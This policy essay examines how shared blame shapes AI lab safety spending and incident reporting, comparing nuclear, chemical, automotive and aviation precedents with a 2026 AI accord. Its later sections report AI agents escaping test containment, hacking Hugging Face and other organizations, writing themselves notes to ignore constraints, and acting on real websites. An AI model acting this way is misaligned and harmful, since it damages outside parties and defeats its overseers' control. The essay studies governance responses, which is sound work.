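Customers have to notice unsafe products before they can punish anyone. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking a developer less often, because checking takes users time or money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns 10 in each round a user adopts its product, for up to ten rounds. Safety costs 3 a round, and the penalty for selling an unsafe product is 1 a round. If the user never checks, the developer makes 7 a round by being safe and 9 by being unsafe. If the user checks and leaves after one bad round, being unsafe earns 9 once, an average of 0.9 a round over the ten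 rounds.

When every product is safe, users see little reason to check, so they stop, and unsafe products become profitable again. Bashir and colleagues find that people widely adopt safe AI only if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to do it at least occasionally. In their model, each user judges one developer. If users who caught one developer also left the others, safe developers would lose customers too, and checking would reward safety less.

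*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) presents a model in which the fear of bad publicity can lead self-interested developers to make safe products, but not if coverage is unreliable or if safety or following the news costs too much. Early coverage of the attack on Hugging Face appeared before anyone knew whose agent was responsible, so it gave people a reason to distrust AI without rewarding careful labs.

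### Few labs, famous brands and a fast race

The assumption that one incident could end every lab's business is the hardest to defend. AI use kept rising after July 2026, and investors still valued Anthropic very highly in November. If each incident instead cost all four labs 10% of their business, a lab that cut its own risk by one percentage point would gain 0.097% of its business if its rivals' risk were 10%, and 0.091% if their risk were 30%. Rivals' carelessness would barely change what a lab gains from its own safety work, so it would be unlikely to trap the labs in a low-safety outcome. But each lab would still receive only a quarter of the industry's gain, so it would spend too little from the industry's point of view.

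A costly new law is closer to a loss that can happen only once. After Congress tightened drug testing in 1962, another dangerous drug could not lead to the same law again. If labs think one more incident anywhere would lead to a strict licensing law, a lab with careless rivals has less reason to prevent its own incidents, since a rival's could trigger the law anyway. It would still want to protect its own brand.

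A lab's response to reckless rivals also depends on whether it gives up money now or future gains for safety. In the four-lab example, a lab spends 10 now and loses it even if a rival ruins the industry. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down gives up some of its chance at a prize that nobody receives after a catastrophe. Reckless rivals then reduce the benefit of caution and the expected loss from slowing down by the same proportion, so their recklessness doesn't in itself make a lab less careful. If labs in the four-lab example gave up future business instead of spending money now, each would accept losing up to 22% of that business to reduce its risk from 30% to 10%, whatever the others did. Real labs do both, since they hire security staff and also delay releases.

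Famous brands reduce free riding more when customers assign the blame than when voters do. A company that buys ChatGPT knows whom to blame if it fails. Many voters have never heard of Anthropic, so they can only form an opinion about AI in general. A lab that cuts corners may therefore keep more of the benefit and share more of the harm with other labs when the result is stricter regulation rather than lost customers.

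Having only a few labs should also help, but perhaps not by much if incidents are rare and the public learns slowly. In Winfree and McCluskey's formula, four firms sharing a reputation would turn down improvements that returned less than $1.40 per dollar if reputation catches up with quality at 50% a year, and less than $5 if it catches up at 5%. Fast competition makes this worse because a lab that could lose its lead within months has less reason to invest in a reputation that takes years to build.

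The models differ on how a lab should react when it learns that a rival has been careless. If the rival's failure could ruin everyone, the lab should spend less on its own safety and more on helping the rival or lobbying for rules. If the lab expects to win the rival's customers, it should spend more on its own safety. Comparing labs' budgets before and after July 2026 could help show which outcome they expect, but labs rarely publish what they spend on safety.

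## What industries did after a disaster at one company

When a disaster at one company can hurt all its rivals, they have a reason to improve that company's safety as well as their own. Within a year of the accident at Three Mile Island, the owners of American nuclear plants set up a joint body to inspect each other's plants. American chemical companies adopted a common safety program in 1988, four years after the disaster at Bhopal, but they mostly trusted each other to follow it instead of carrying out inspections.

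### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at a reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. Operators at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had made the same mistake with the same kind of valve eighteen months earlier but caught it in time. The accident was partly caused by problems the plants shared, and nobody had passed the lesson from Davis-Besse on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

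Before the end of the year, the companies that owned nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. The best-known account of what followed is *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews. It describes the industry's safety practices before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change. The title refers to the owners' belief that another accident at any plant could ruin them all.

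Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks to watch people work. The team includes experienced operators on loan from other companies, who know where a plant's staff are likely to cut corners. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It doesn't publish the grades, but the companies' chief executives meet once a year and learn every plant's grade. An executive whose plant has done badly has to face other executives whose businesses depend on that plant.

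A bad grade also costs a plant money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that INPO's inspections affect what a plant pays for insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the plant owners jointly own. The blogger Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

Devanney thinks insurance is also why the owners founded INPO. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires every owner to contribute if an accident at one plant does more damage than that plant's insurance covers. But in 1979 an owner owed at most $5 million per reactor, much less than a long shutdown would have cost, so fear of what the government might do next was probably a stronger motive.

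The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body, can take away a plant's license. It can also investigate an accident and then change the rules for every plant. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, which led to a research program and, five years later, to new fire safety rules.

INPO has needed the NRC's help with at least one stubborn member. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that INPO engineered the removal of a plant owner's two top executives by passing damaging information to the NRC. The company appears to be Philadelphia Electric, which owned the Peach Bottom plant. INPO had criticized Peach Bottom for years without much result. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, and the executives left the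 following year.

### How much safer the plants became

A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one a year by the mid-1990s. Reactors also went from producing less than 60% of the electricity they could at full capacity in 1980 to about 90% in 2002. These figures are good evidence that people were running the plants better, since an automatic shutdown usually means that something has gone wrong, even though it isn't itself an accident.

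They are weaker evidence about INPO. Every owner joined, so researchers have no American plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also added many requirements after Three Mile Island, and owners wanted to avoid shutdowns because an idle reactor earns nothing. INPO probably deserves some credit, given how closely its inspectors looked at exactly this kind of problem, but nobody can say how much.

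No American reactor has melted down since 1979, but that is limited evidence that reactors became safer. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, quotes a critic of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who said the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50-50. If that estimate was right and safety never improved, the industry still had about an even chance of going twenty years without a severe accident, and about a one-in-four chance of going forty.

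Nuclear plants have also had close calls. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. By 2011 INPO had been inspecting plants for three decades. That year the NRC still opened 15 special inspections into problems at plants, and many of these problems arose because owners had tolerated known safety defects, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2011* (2012).

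POGO's main complaint was that the NRC had, as an NRC official put it in 1987, "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". INPO may well have helped the industry avoid stricter rules. If so, its net effect on safety depends on what those rules would have achieved, and the shutdown figures don't measure that.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The factory belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) found that shares in 47 other chemical companies also fell. They fell less at companies that had written more about the environment in their earlier annual reports.

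The industry's main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a Canadian program called Responsible Care in 1988. Its members had to follow codes of practice on matters including pollution, accident prevention and emergency planning. In the early years, members reported on their own progress without any required outside check, and those that did badly faced little risk of penalties from the association. Outside certification became compulsory only in the 2000s.

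King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 factories that had to report their toxic emissions to the government, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. They found that members polluted more than non-members and improved more slowly.

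We'd expect the opposite if the program worked, or even if it did nothing, because dirtier factories usually have more cheap ways to cut emissions. Still, joining may not have caused the slow progress, because companies that expected trouble cutting emissions had more reason to want the program's good name. A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this self-selection and still found about 16% more pollution at members' factories than at comparable non-members' factories.

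But Responsible Care was a response to an accident, and its record on accidents looks much better. *Testing the Effects of Self-regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 factories, a cut of 69%. To separate the effect of joining from existing differences between members and non-members, the economists used pressure from regulators over pollution, which made companies more likely to join. This works only if that pressure had no other effect on accidents. Companies under such pressure may well take more care about everything, so 69% could be too high.

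If both results are roughly right, shared blame could explain the difference. An explosion at one factory makes the news and hurts every chemical company, so companies have a reason to pressure careless ones. Hardly anyone notices when a factory's routine emissions are slightly too high, so its rivals have little to lose by ignoring them.

### Two ways to protect a shared reputation

*Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem* (King, Lenox and Barnett, 2002) calls this kind of shared reputation a "reputation commons", by analogy with a pasture that any farmer can overgraze. It describes two broad strategies for companies that share one. They can raise standards across the industry so that fewer failures happen, or they can make it easier for outsiders to tell companies apart, so that a failure hurts mainly the company responsible.

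INPO follows the first strategy, and it discourages the second by keeping plants' grades secret. If the public could look up every plant's grade, the owner of an excellent plant would have less to fear from an accident at a bad one, and so less reason to lend it experienced staff. But published grades would also give each owner a stronger reason to look after its own plant. The best and worst companies are likely to disagree about which strategy to use, since showing the public which companies are more careful helps the best at the expense of the worst.

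Outsiders could have used Responsible Care membership to identify clean companies if only clean companies had joined, but King and Lenox found that dirtier ones were more likely to join. In an invented example, 50 of 100 companies are clean and 50 are dirty, and 25 of the clean ones and 40 of the dirty ones join. Then 62% of members are dirty, compared with 29% of non-members, so a buyer who preferred members would be more likely to end up with a dirty supplier.

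Responsible Care nevertheless seems to have protected chemical companies' reputations. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect shrank after the industry set up the program.

An industry program can reduce spillover without making any factory safer if it makes new laws less likely. Suppose investors think an accident has a 20% chance of leading to a law that would cost every chemical company 5% of its value. Rivals' shares should then fall by 1%. If legislators give the program time to work and the chance of a law drops to 10%, the fall should be only 0.5%. Similarly, a promise can reassure the public even if nobody has checked it.

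That may not be the whole explanation for Barnett and King's result. If membership prevented accidents, investors had good reason to treat an explosion at another company as less of a warning about members. The government also began publishing each factory's emissions in the late 1980s, so investors could compare companies themselves, whether or not those companies belonged to the program. It is hard to separate these causes by comparing share prices before and after 1988.

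Why spillover shrinks makes little difference to the companies, though. Once it does, each company has less reason to pay for safety at the others, so a program that reassures people can weaken the companies' motive to improve it.

### When a rival's failure is an opportunity

Medical device companies seem to respond differently to a competitor's failure than to their own. In *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, Ball, Macher and Stern (2018) studied medical device recalls alongside companies' applications to the US Food and Drug Administration to sell new devices. A company's new applications slowed down after its own recall but sped up after a competitor's.

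That looks like the competitive effect. After a recall, a company's engineers have to spend time fixing the problem, and its rivals hurry to win the customers it is about to lose. Some of the rivals' new devices may have been safer versions of old ones, prompted by the competitor's trouble, and others may have been rushed. We can't tell which from the number of applications, so the study is better evidence that companies react to a competitor's recall than that they learn from it.

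Competition may explain why device recalls led to nothing like INPO. When a hospital stops buying one company's pacemakers, its patients still need pacemakers, so the other manufacturers stand to gain. Nuclear plant owners couldn't win customers from each other in this way.

### The AI accord of September 2026

AI labs compete for each other's customers but face the same legislators. On September 29, 2026, two months after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred term for AI). The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

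*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company agreed to. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and so will an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure any problems get fixed.

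Trump's argument for the accord resembled Rees's account of the nuclear industry. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" because their businesses were at stake if something went wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But under the accord each company polices itself, and Google, for example, doesn't inspect OpenAI. The only joint work the companies agreed to is meeting regularly and developing common standards.

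In December the companies agreed that each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by December 31, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By January 31 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance, but nobody has set a date for finishing an audit.

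The accord also doesn't define what qualifications auditors need, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A lab could hire the same firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to the controls it was confident about. Desai runs a company that sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter requirements, but her objection is a good one. INPO avoids the problem because plant owners don't choose their inspectors.

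| | Nuclear plants (INPO) | Chemicals (Responsible Care, early years) | AI (2026 accord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every US plant owner | Members of the main trade group | Six companies |
| Who checks | A joint team, with operators from other plants | Each company itself | Each company, plus an auditor it hires |
| Who sees the results | INPO, the other chief executives and the insurer | The trade group | The company's own board committee |
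| What a bad result costs | Pressure from peers and higher premiums | Very little | No stated penalty |
| What the government can do | Shut the plant | Enforce ordinary pollution and safety laws | Investigate under existing laws |

On paper, the accord starts out stronger than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program did, because it already calls for outside auditors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Responsible Care also became stricter, but it took well over a decade to require outside certification.

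The AI labs have some of the conditions that made INPO possible. They are few, their leaders know each other, and several have had similar failures. By the time of the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta had also disclosed an incident. Each lab can therefore see that what happened to another could easily have happened to it.

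The six companies also have an industry body through which they could act together, the Frontier Model Forum. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the government's AI task force will communicate with the companies through the Forum. The Forum could in principle hire its own inspectors and show every chief executive the results, as INPO does.

Competition would make this much harder for AI labs than it was for nuclear plants. In 1979 most American electricity companies were local monopolies, and state regulators usually let them recover the cost of safety from their customers. A company in Pennsylvania could send its best operator to help a plant in Ohio without losing any business. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see plans and methods that Anthropic spends billions developing to stay ahead of OpenAI. Independent inspectors would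 solve part of this problem, but most people who know enough about the newest models work for the labs.

AI companies can also stay out of the accord because they don't need it to get anything, whereas a plant owner that left INPO would have had trouble getting insurance. Microsoft and Amazon develop models but did not sign, and neither did any lab outside the United States. If a non-member has the next serious incident, people who distrust AI in general will blame the six signatories as well.

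The accord has no equivalent of the NRC behind it. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. In October the task force warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception, which gives the commitments a little force. But the White House described them as things the companies "will aim" to do, and it's hard to prove that a company didn't aim to do something.

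Fear of future laws may partly make up for this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports an argument that a constant threat of stricter regulation helps keep the nuclear industry's arrangement working. AI companies face a similar threat, since Congress has several bills before it and Democrats are about to take control. But the companies know that Trump opposes federal AI safety legislation and could veto it, so for now the threat is weaker than it looks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes researchers as quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on methods from nuclear power and other dangerous industries, but in nuclear power a regulator backed those methods.

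Lawsuits could partly replace insurance premiums as a financial reason for labs to be careful. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports. If courts award large damages, insurers may ask to see how a lab tests its models before they cover it. Unlike a drop in trust, damages would fall mainly on the lab at fault, so a lab would benefit from being careful even if the public couldn't tell it from the others.

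At present the accord doesn't help the public do that. The hospital administrator wants to know whether her supplier passed its audit, but the report will go to the company's board, which doesn't have to show it to her. If companies publish only favorable reports, she should treat silence as a bad sign, provided she knows an audit took place.

The chemical industry's record also suggests that the accord is most likely to improve conduct where one company's failure would embarrass the others. The companies singled out models that hack into other systems, the kind of failure that made news in July and led legislators to look at every lab, and they share an interest in preventing another. They have less reason to press each other about a chatbot that gives slightly worse medical advice than it should, because, like a factory's routine emissions, it can do harm for years without embarrassing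 other companies.

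## Whether shared blame encourages or discourages incident reporting

A lab often learns about a failure before anyone outside. It can then publish an incident report (a company's account of a failure or near miss), share it privately with a regulator or other labs, or say nothing. If the public blames every lab for one lab's failure, a public report could also hurt the lab's rivals, who may prefer that it say nothing.

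### When it pays to report

Suppose a lab discovers that its model broke into a stranger's website during a test. With invented numbers, announcing this would cost the lab 100 in lost customers and legal trouble. If the lab keeps quiet and someone else reveals the break-in, it loses the 100 anyway, plus another 150 for having hidden it. Reporting also brings a gain of 5, because other labs can suggest fixes and are less likely to repeat the mistake. If q is the chance that someone else would reveal the break-in, reporting pays when

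100 < q × (100 + 150) + 5

or when q is more than 38%.

A larger penalty for concealment makes reporting more attractive. If the penalty were 400, reporting would be the better choice whenever q was above 19%. A larger penalty for the break-in itself makes reporting less attractive. If the lab lost 150 for the break-in whether or not it came forward, the threshold would rise to 48%. A court that awards the same damages whether a lab confessed or got caught may make labs more careful, but it also discourages them from reporting.

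If the lab has three rivals that would each lose 10 to contagion if the break-in became public, a 40% chance of exposure gives them a combined expected loss of 12. The lab gains 5 by reporting, but its report makes the rivals' combined loss of 30 certain, which raises their expected loss by 18. They would rather the lab kept quiet unless the report helps them fix something worth at least that much.

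Rivals should feel differently about a confidential report, which gives them the fix without alarming their customers. Suppose that writing one takes 1.5 in staff time and adds one percentage point to the chance of a leak that would lose the reporting lab 250. The expected loss from a leak rises by 2.5, for a total of 4. In return, the lab gets advice worth 2, and each of its three rivals becomes 10 percentage points less likely to have an incident that would lose the lab 10. That lower risk is worth 3 to the lab, so it gains 5 in total and comes out ahead by 1.

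With a competitive effect instead of contagion, the lab would keep the fix to itself. If it gained 10 in new customers from each rival's incident, it would lose 3 by preventing those incidents instead of gaining 3. The type of effect matters little for a public report, since the threshold only moves from 38% to 40%, but it can determine whether the lab files a confidential one. Shared blame therefore gives labs reason to warn each other and to keep those warnings from the public.

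Shared blame may also mean that a public report does less harm to a lab that isn't the first to publish one. In the hospital administrator example, which uses invented numbers, a second lab's incident raised her estimate of the chance that AI is hazard-prone from 56% to 86%. A third would raise it only to 97%, because her estimate is already high.

### Carmakers that hide in the herd

Carmakers seem to find it cheaper to follow another company's recall than to go first. *Hiding in the Herd*, by Ujjal Mukherjee and colleagues, examined 3,117 car recalls over 48 years using a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. It found that 73% of recalls came in clusters, which formed after 16 days without a recall. On average, a cluster lasted 34 days and included 7.6 recalls after the first.

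The stock market penalty for the first recall in a cluster was up to 67% larger than for later ones. The advantage of recalling later shrank as more time passed after the first recall, and the penalty for recalling first grew with the time since the previous cluster ended.

If the same ratio applied to the lab, it would lose 100 by announcing a break-in first and 60 by announcing it after another lab had announced one. Following would be worthwhile if the chance of exposure was above 26%, compared with 38% for going first. A lab that put the chance at 30% would therefore keep quiet until a rival reported a similar incident, and then report its own. If every lab were in that position, none would report first.

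Clustering doesn't prove that carmakers delay recalls on purpose. ExpertFile's *Study of auto recalls shows carmakers delay announcements* quotes George Ball, one of the researchers, as saying they do so "either consciously or unconsciously". Recalls may also cluster because they share a cause. When Takata's airbags turned out to be dangerous, many carmakers had to recall cars with the same part, so their recalls could cluster without any of them waiting for the others.

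The smaller penalty might also be partly an illusion, because share prices may already have reflected part of the cost, as with the car recalls from the 1970s. Suppose a rival's recall raises investors' estimate of a carmaker's own risk from 10% to 46%. When the carmaker then announces its recall, its shares drop by 54% of the full cost instead of 90%, which would produce the whole 67% difference. But the carmaker would have saved nothing by waiting, because its shares would already have lost the other 36% on the day of its rival's recall.

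The researchers recommend requiring carmakers to state when they first knew about a defect. Medical device companies already give the US Food and Drug Administration this date, so the agency can measure how long they waited. Wowak, another of the researchers, says in an article from Notre Dame's Mendoza business school that the car safety regulator doesn't ask for it. Comparing that date with the date of disclosure would make it much easier to tell a company that waited for cover from one that had only just found the problem.

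### Sharing security problems with rivals

Economists have studied confidential reporting mainly in computer security, where the US government has encouraged companies since the late 1990s to tell each other about break-ins. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two companies that can each benefit from the other's security spending.

Suppose two companies would each spend 10 on security if neither shared information, and a company that shares passes on half the benefit of whatever it spends. If both share, each can be as secure as before while spending only 6.7. If one stops sharing, the other has to go back to spending 10 but still passes on the equivalent of 5, so the company that stopped needs to spend only 5. Each is therefore tempted to stop, and if both do, both go back to spending 10.

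Making both companies share would save them money but wouldn't always make them safer, because each might cut its own spending too far. In one of the paper's examples, sharing raises the chance of a breach from 0.185% to 0.194%.

Gordon and colleagues suggest that an industry body could charge each company for the other's actual losses and refund a fixed amount. A company that withheld a useful warning would then pay for the other's resulting losses. But the body would have to measure those losses, which is hard if much of the damage is lost trust.

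The model omits customers, who may leave a company after learning about a breach. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) includes them. In their model, a company that tells an industry group about its breaches risks a leak. The leak does less damage if a rival has also told the group about its own breaches, because customers then have less reason to switch. With invented weights in one of the paper's formulas, a company that shares everything loses 10 if it does so alone and 3 if its rival does the same. So when one company shares more, the other wants to share more too.

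This only works if customers find the cooperation reassuring. Gal-Or and Ghose find that neither company would share anything if one company's sharing lowered demand for the other's product. Their conclusion that companies share more in more competitive industries also depends on customers being reassured, and on the companies competing mainly on price. AI labs compete at least as much on what their models can do, and details of a failed test might help a rival improve its model.

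Companies worry about leaks. In 2003, the security firm NGSS cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored center for reporting software flaws, after accusing it of passing information about flaws to third parties.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

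The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of aviation mistakes in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes names before passing on lessons.

The FAA also offers limited immunity. It won't fine or suspend someone who filed a report within ten days if the violation was unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and was the person's first in five years. The agency can still record the violation.

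In the disclosure model, confidentiality and immunity reduce what a person stands to lose by reporting from 100 to almost nothing, so people report even when nobody would have caught them. NASA has received more than two million reports, which shows that people will admit mistakes when it is safe to do so. The total can't tell us how many crashes the reports prevented, partly because airlines were also installing better equipment, including alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

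The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for a confidential AI incident hub modeled partly on the FAA's system. A federal agency, probably the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would run it, and only government agencies could see sensitive details about AI systems.

An aviation-style reporting system for AI would miss some of the incidents people care about most. Aviation's immunity for reporters doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a model's break-in at another company could be both. Aviation reports also come from individuals, who mostly want to protect their own licenses, whereas an AI engineer can face the problem that reporting an incident hurts her employer. Individual reports could still be useful. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring had no outside body like NASA to report to when the executives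 chose to keep testing quickly.

### One disclosure after another

OpenAI's admission on July 21 that its models had attacked Hugging Face doesn't show much about its willingness to report incidents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own models on July 20. By then Hugging Face had good reason to look for the attacker, so the chance of exposure was high.

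Anthropic's disclosure nine days later is more informative. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after reading OpenAI's account and found six in which its models had reached the internet and broken into real systems, across three organizations. The earliest incidents dated to April.

The two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything, so they probably wouldn't have exposed it. It reported anyway.

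Several things may have made it easier for Anthropic to disclose its incidents. Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environments, knew about them and also worked for OpenAI. Anthropic was a few months from selling shares to the public, and investors could have sued it for hiding a known incident. OpenAI had also just announced something worse. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed how its own incidents differed. For example, OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, while Anthropic's had used an internet connection that someone left open by mistake.

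The dates suggest that Anthropic was not hiding in the herd, though its disclosure resembles that. Anthropic says it began its review on July 23, found all three incidents by the next day, told the affected organizations on July 27 and published on July 30. If that is right, it began looking because of OpenAI's disclosure and did not withhold a known problem until a rival went first. Anthropic also volunteered the date it found the incidents, which carmakers don't have to give, so outsiders can at least ask whether it is accurate.

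On August 4 OpenAI disclosed an incident that closely resembled one of Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In both, a model attacked a real organization that had the same name as the fictional target. Irregular found OpenAI's case, most likely by checking its work for OpenAI after the problem with Anthropic's tests came to light. If so, one disclosure had led to a second, which then led to a third.

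OpenAI kept adding to its own account, and by July 29 it was reporting that the agent had also breached other services (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other*). In September it published a procedure for disclosing misaligned behavior, where a model pursues aims that nobody intended, along with six examples. In one, a model repeatedly wrote itself notes to ignore its normal constraints.

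Under OpenAI's new procedure, any employee can flag a case and appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against publishing it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI will publish cases within 6 business days if they are ready and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties will take longer. A model may have hurt someone outside the company in these cases, so the reports the public has most reason to want may take the longest to appear.

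The earliest of the six examples dated from the previous October. OpenAI said its lack of a systematic approach had made earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The disclosure procedure is voluntary, so OpenAI can still withhold a case.

Anthropic reported more incidents in October. During tests in May and August, one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself told the government and that the department processed none of the applications.

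### What outsiders found first

The labs were not always the first to report. On the same day as OpenAI's August disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute said it had recorded 19 actions against real people and organizations during its own tests the previous month. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Axios reports that the actions came from a few connected behaviors, so the counts don't measure the models' relative danger.

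In the clearest case of a lab staying silent, OpenAI's agents left thousands of messages for each other on an abandoned German website for software developers. Outside researchers published the story on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks.

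The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment, similar to examples it had already shared, and not as a security breach. That may well be how it looked to people busy with the Hugging Face attack. The disclosure model also predicts this response when a company thinks nobody will find an incident.

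OpenAI released its procedure within two weeks of the exposure. Between the exposure and the release, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent the company a letter demanding a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment. The letter included a remark that Time magazine attributed to an OpenAI employee: "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while." Once outsiders have found one hidden incident, a company has to assume they will find others.

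Reuters found that agents had also left data on a high-school teacher's chemistry site and on the personal websites of Polish technology workers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. CTech carried another report, based on unnamed sources, about earlier containment failures at OpenAI.

Outsiders can find only incidents that leave a trace outside the company. A stranger can come across odd posts on a dead website, but nobody outside OpenAI could have seen a model's notes to itself during training. For incidents that leave only internal traces, the chance of exposure depends almost entirely on employees, so it should usually be well below 38%.

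The number of unreported incidents may be very large. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models did something an outside evaluator would find problematic. Many of these cases weren't public, and most weren't known to have caused harm. Some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave.

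The same day, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) called for a temporary recall of all general-purpose AI agents. Marcus had long warned about agents, so he needed little persuading. But a total like this makes it easy to blame every lab, because it doesn't show how many incidents each lab had, how serious they were or how many tests the labs had run. Anthropic's July report, by contrast, implied a rate of about one break-in per 23,500 runs reviewed.

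Disclosure has also had negative consequences. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, sued OpenAI on September 29 over the Hugging Face attack, seeking a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. The next day, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman had declined an invitation to it. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested that developers should pay for whatever damage their systems cause.

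OpenAI couldn't have avoided most of this by keeping quiet, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. Anthropic might have been able to, because the victims hadn't noticed the break-ins it disclosed. Two and a half months after Anthropic's disclosure, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies. If regulators treat them the same way, other labs may conclude that voluntary disclosure doesn't help.

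### Who has to report an AI incident

The table compares the main channels as of early December 2026, and includes OpenAI's own procedure for comparison.

| Channel | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it, and how soon | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents, mainly those involving death, injury or a risk of catastrophe | The state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
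| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | State regulators within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models (signing the code is voluntary) | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and national authorities; under the code, within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Has applied since August 2025 |
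| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies, by agreement | Threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities | Other members, with no public deadline | Running since 2025 |
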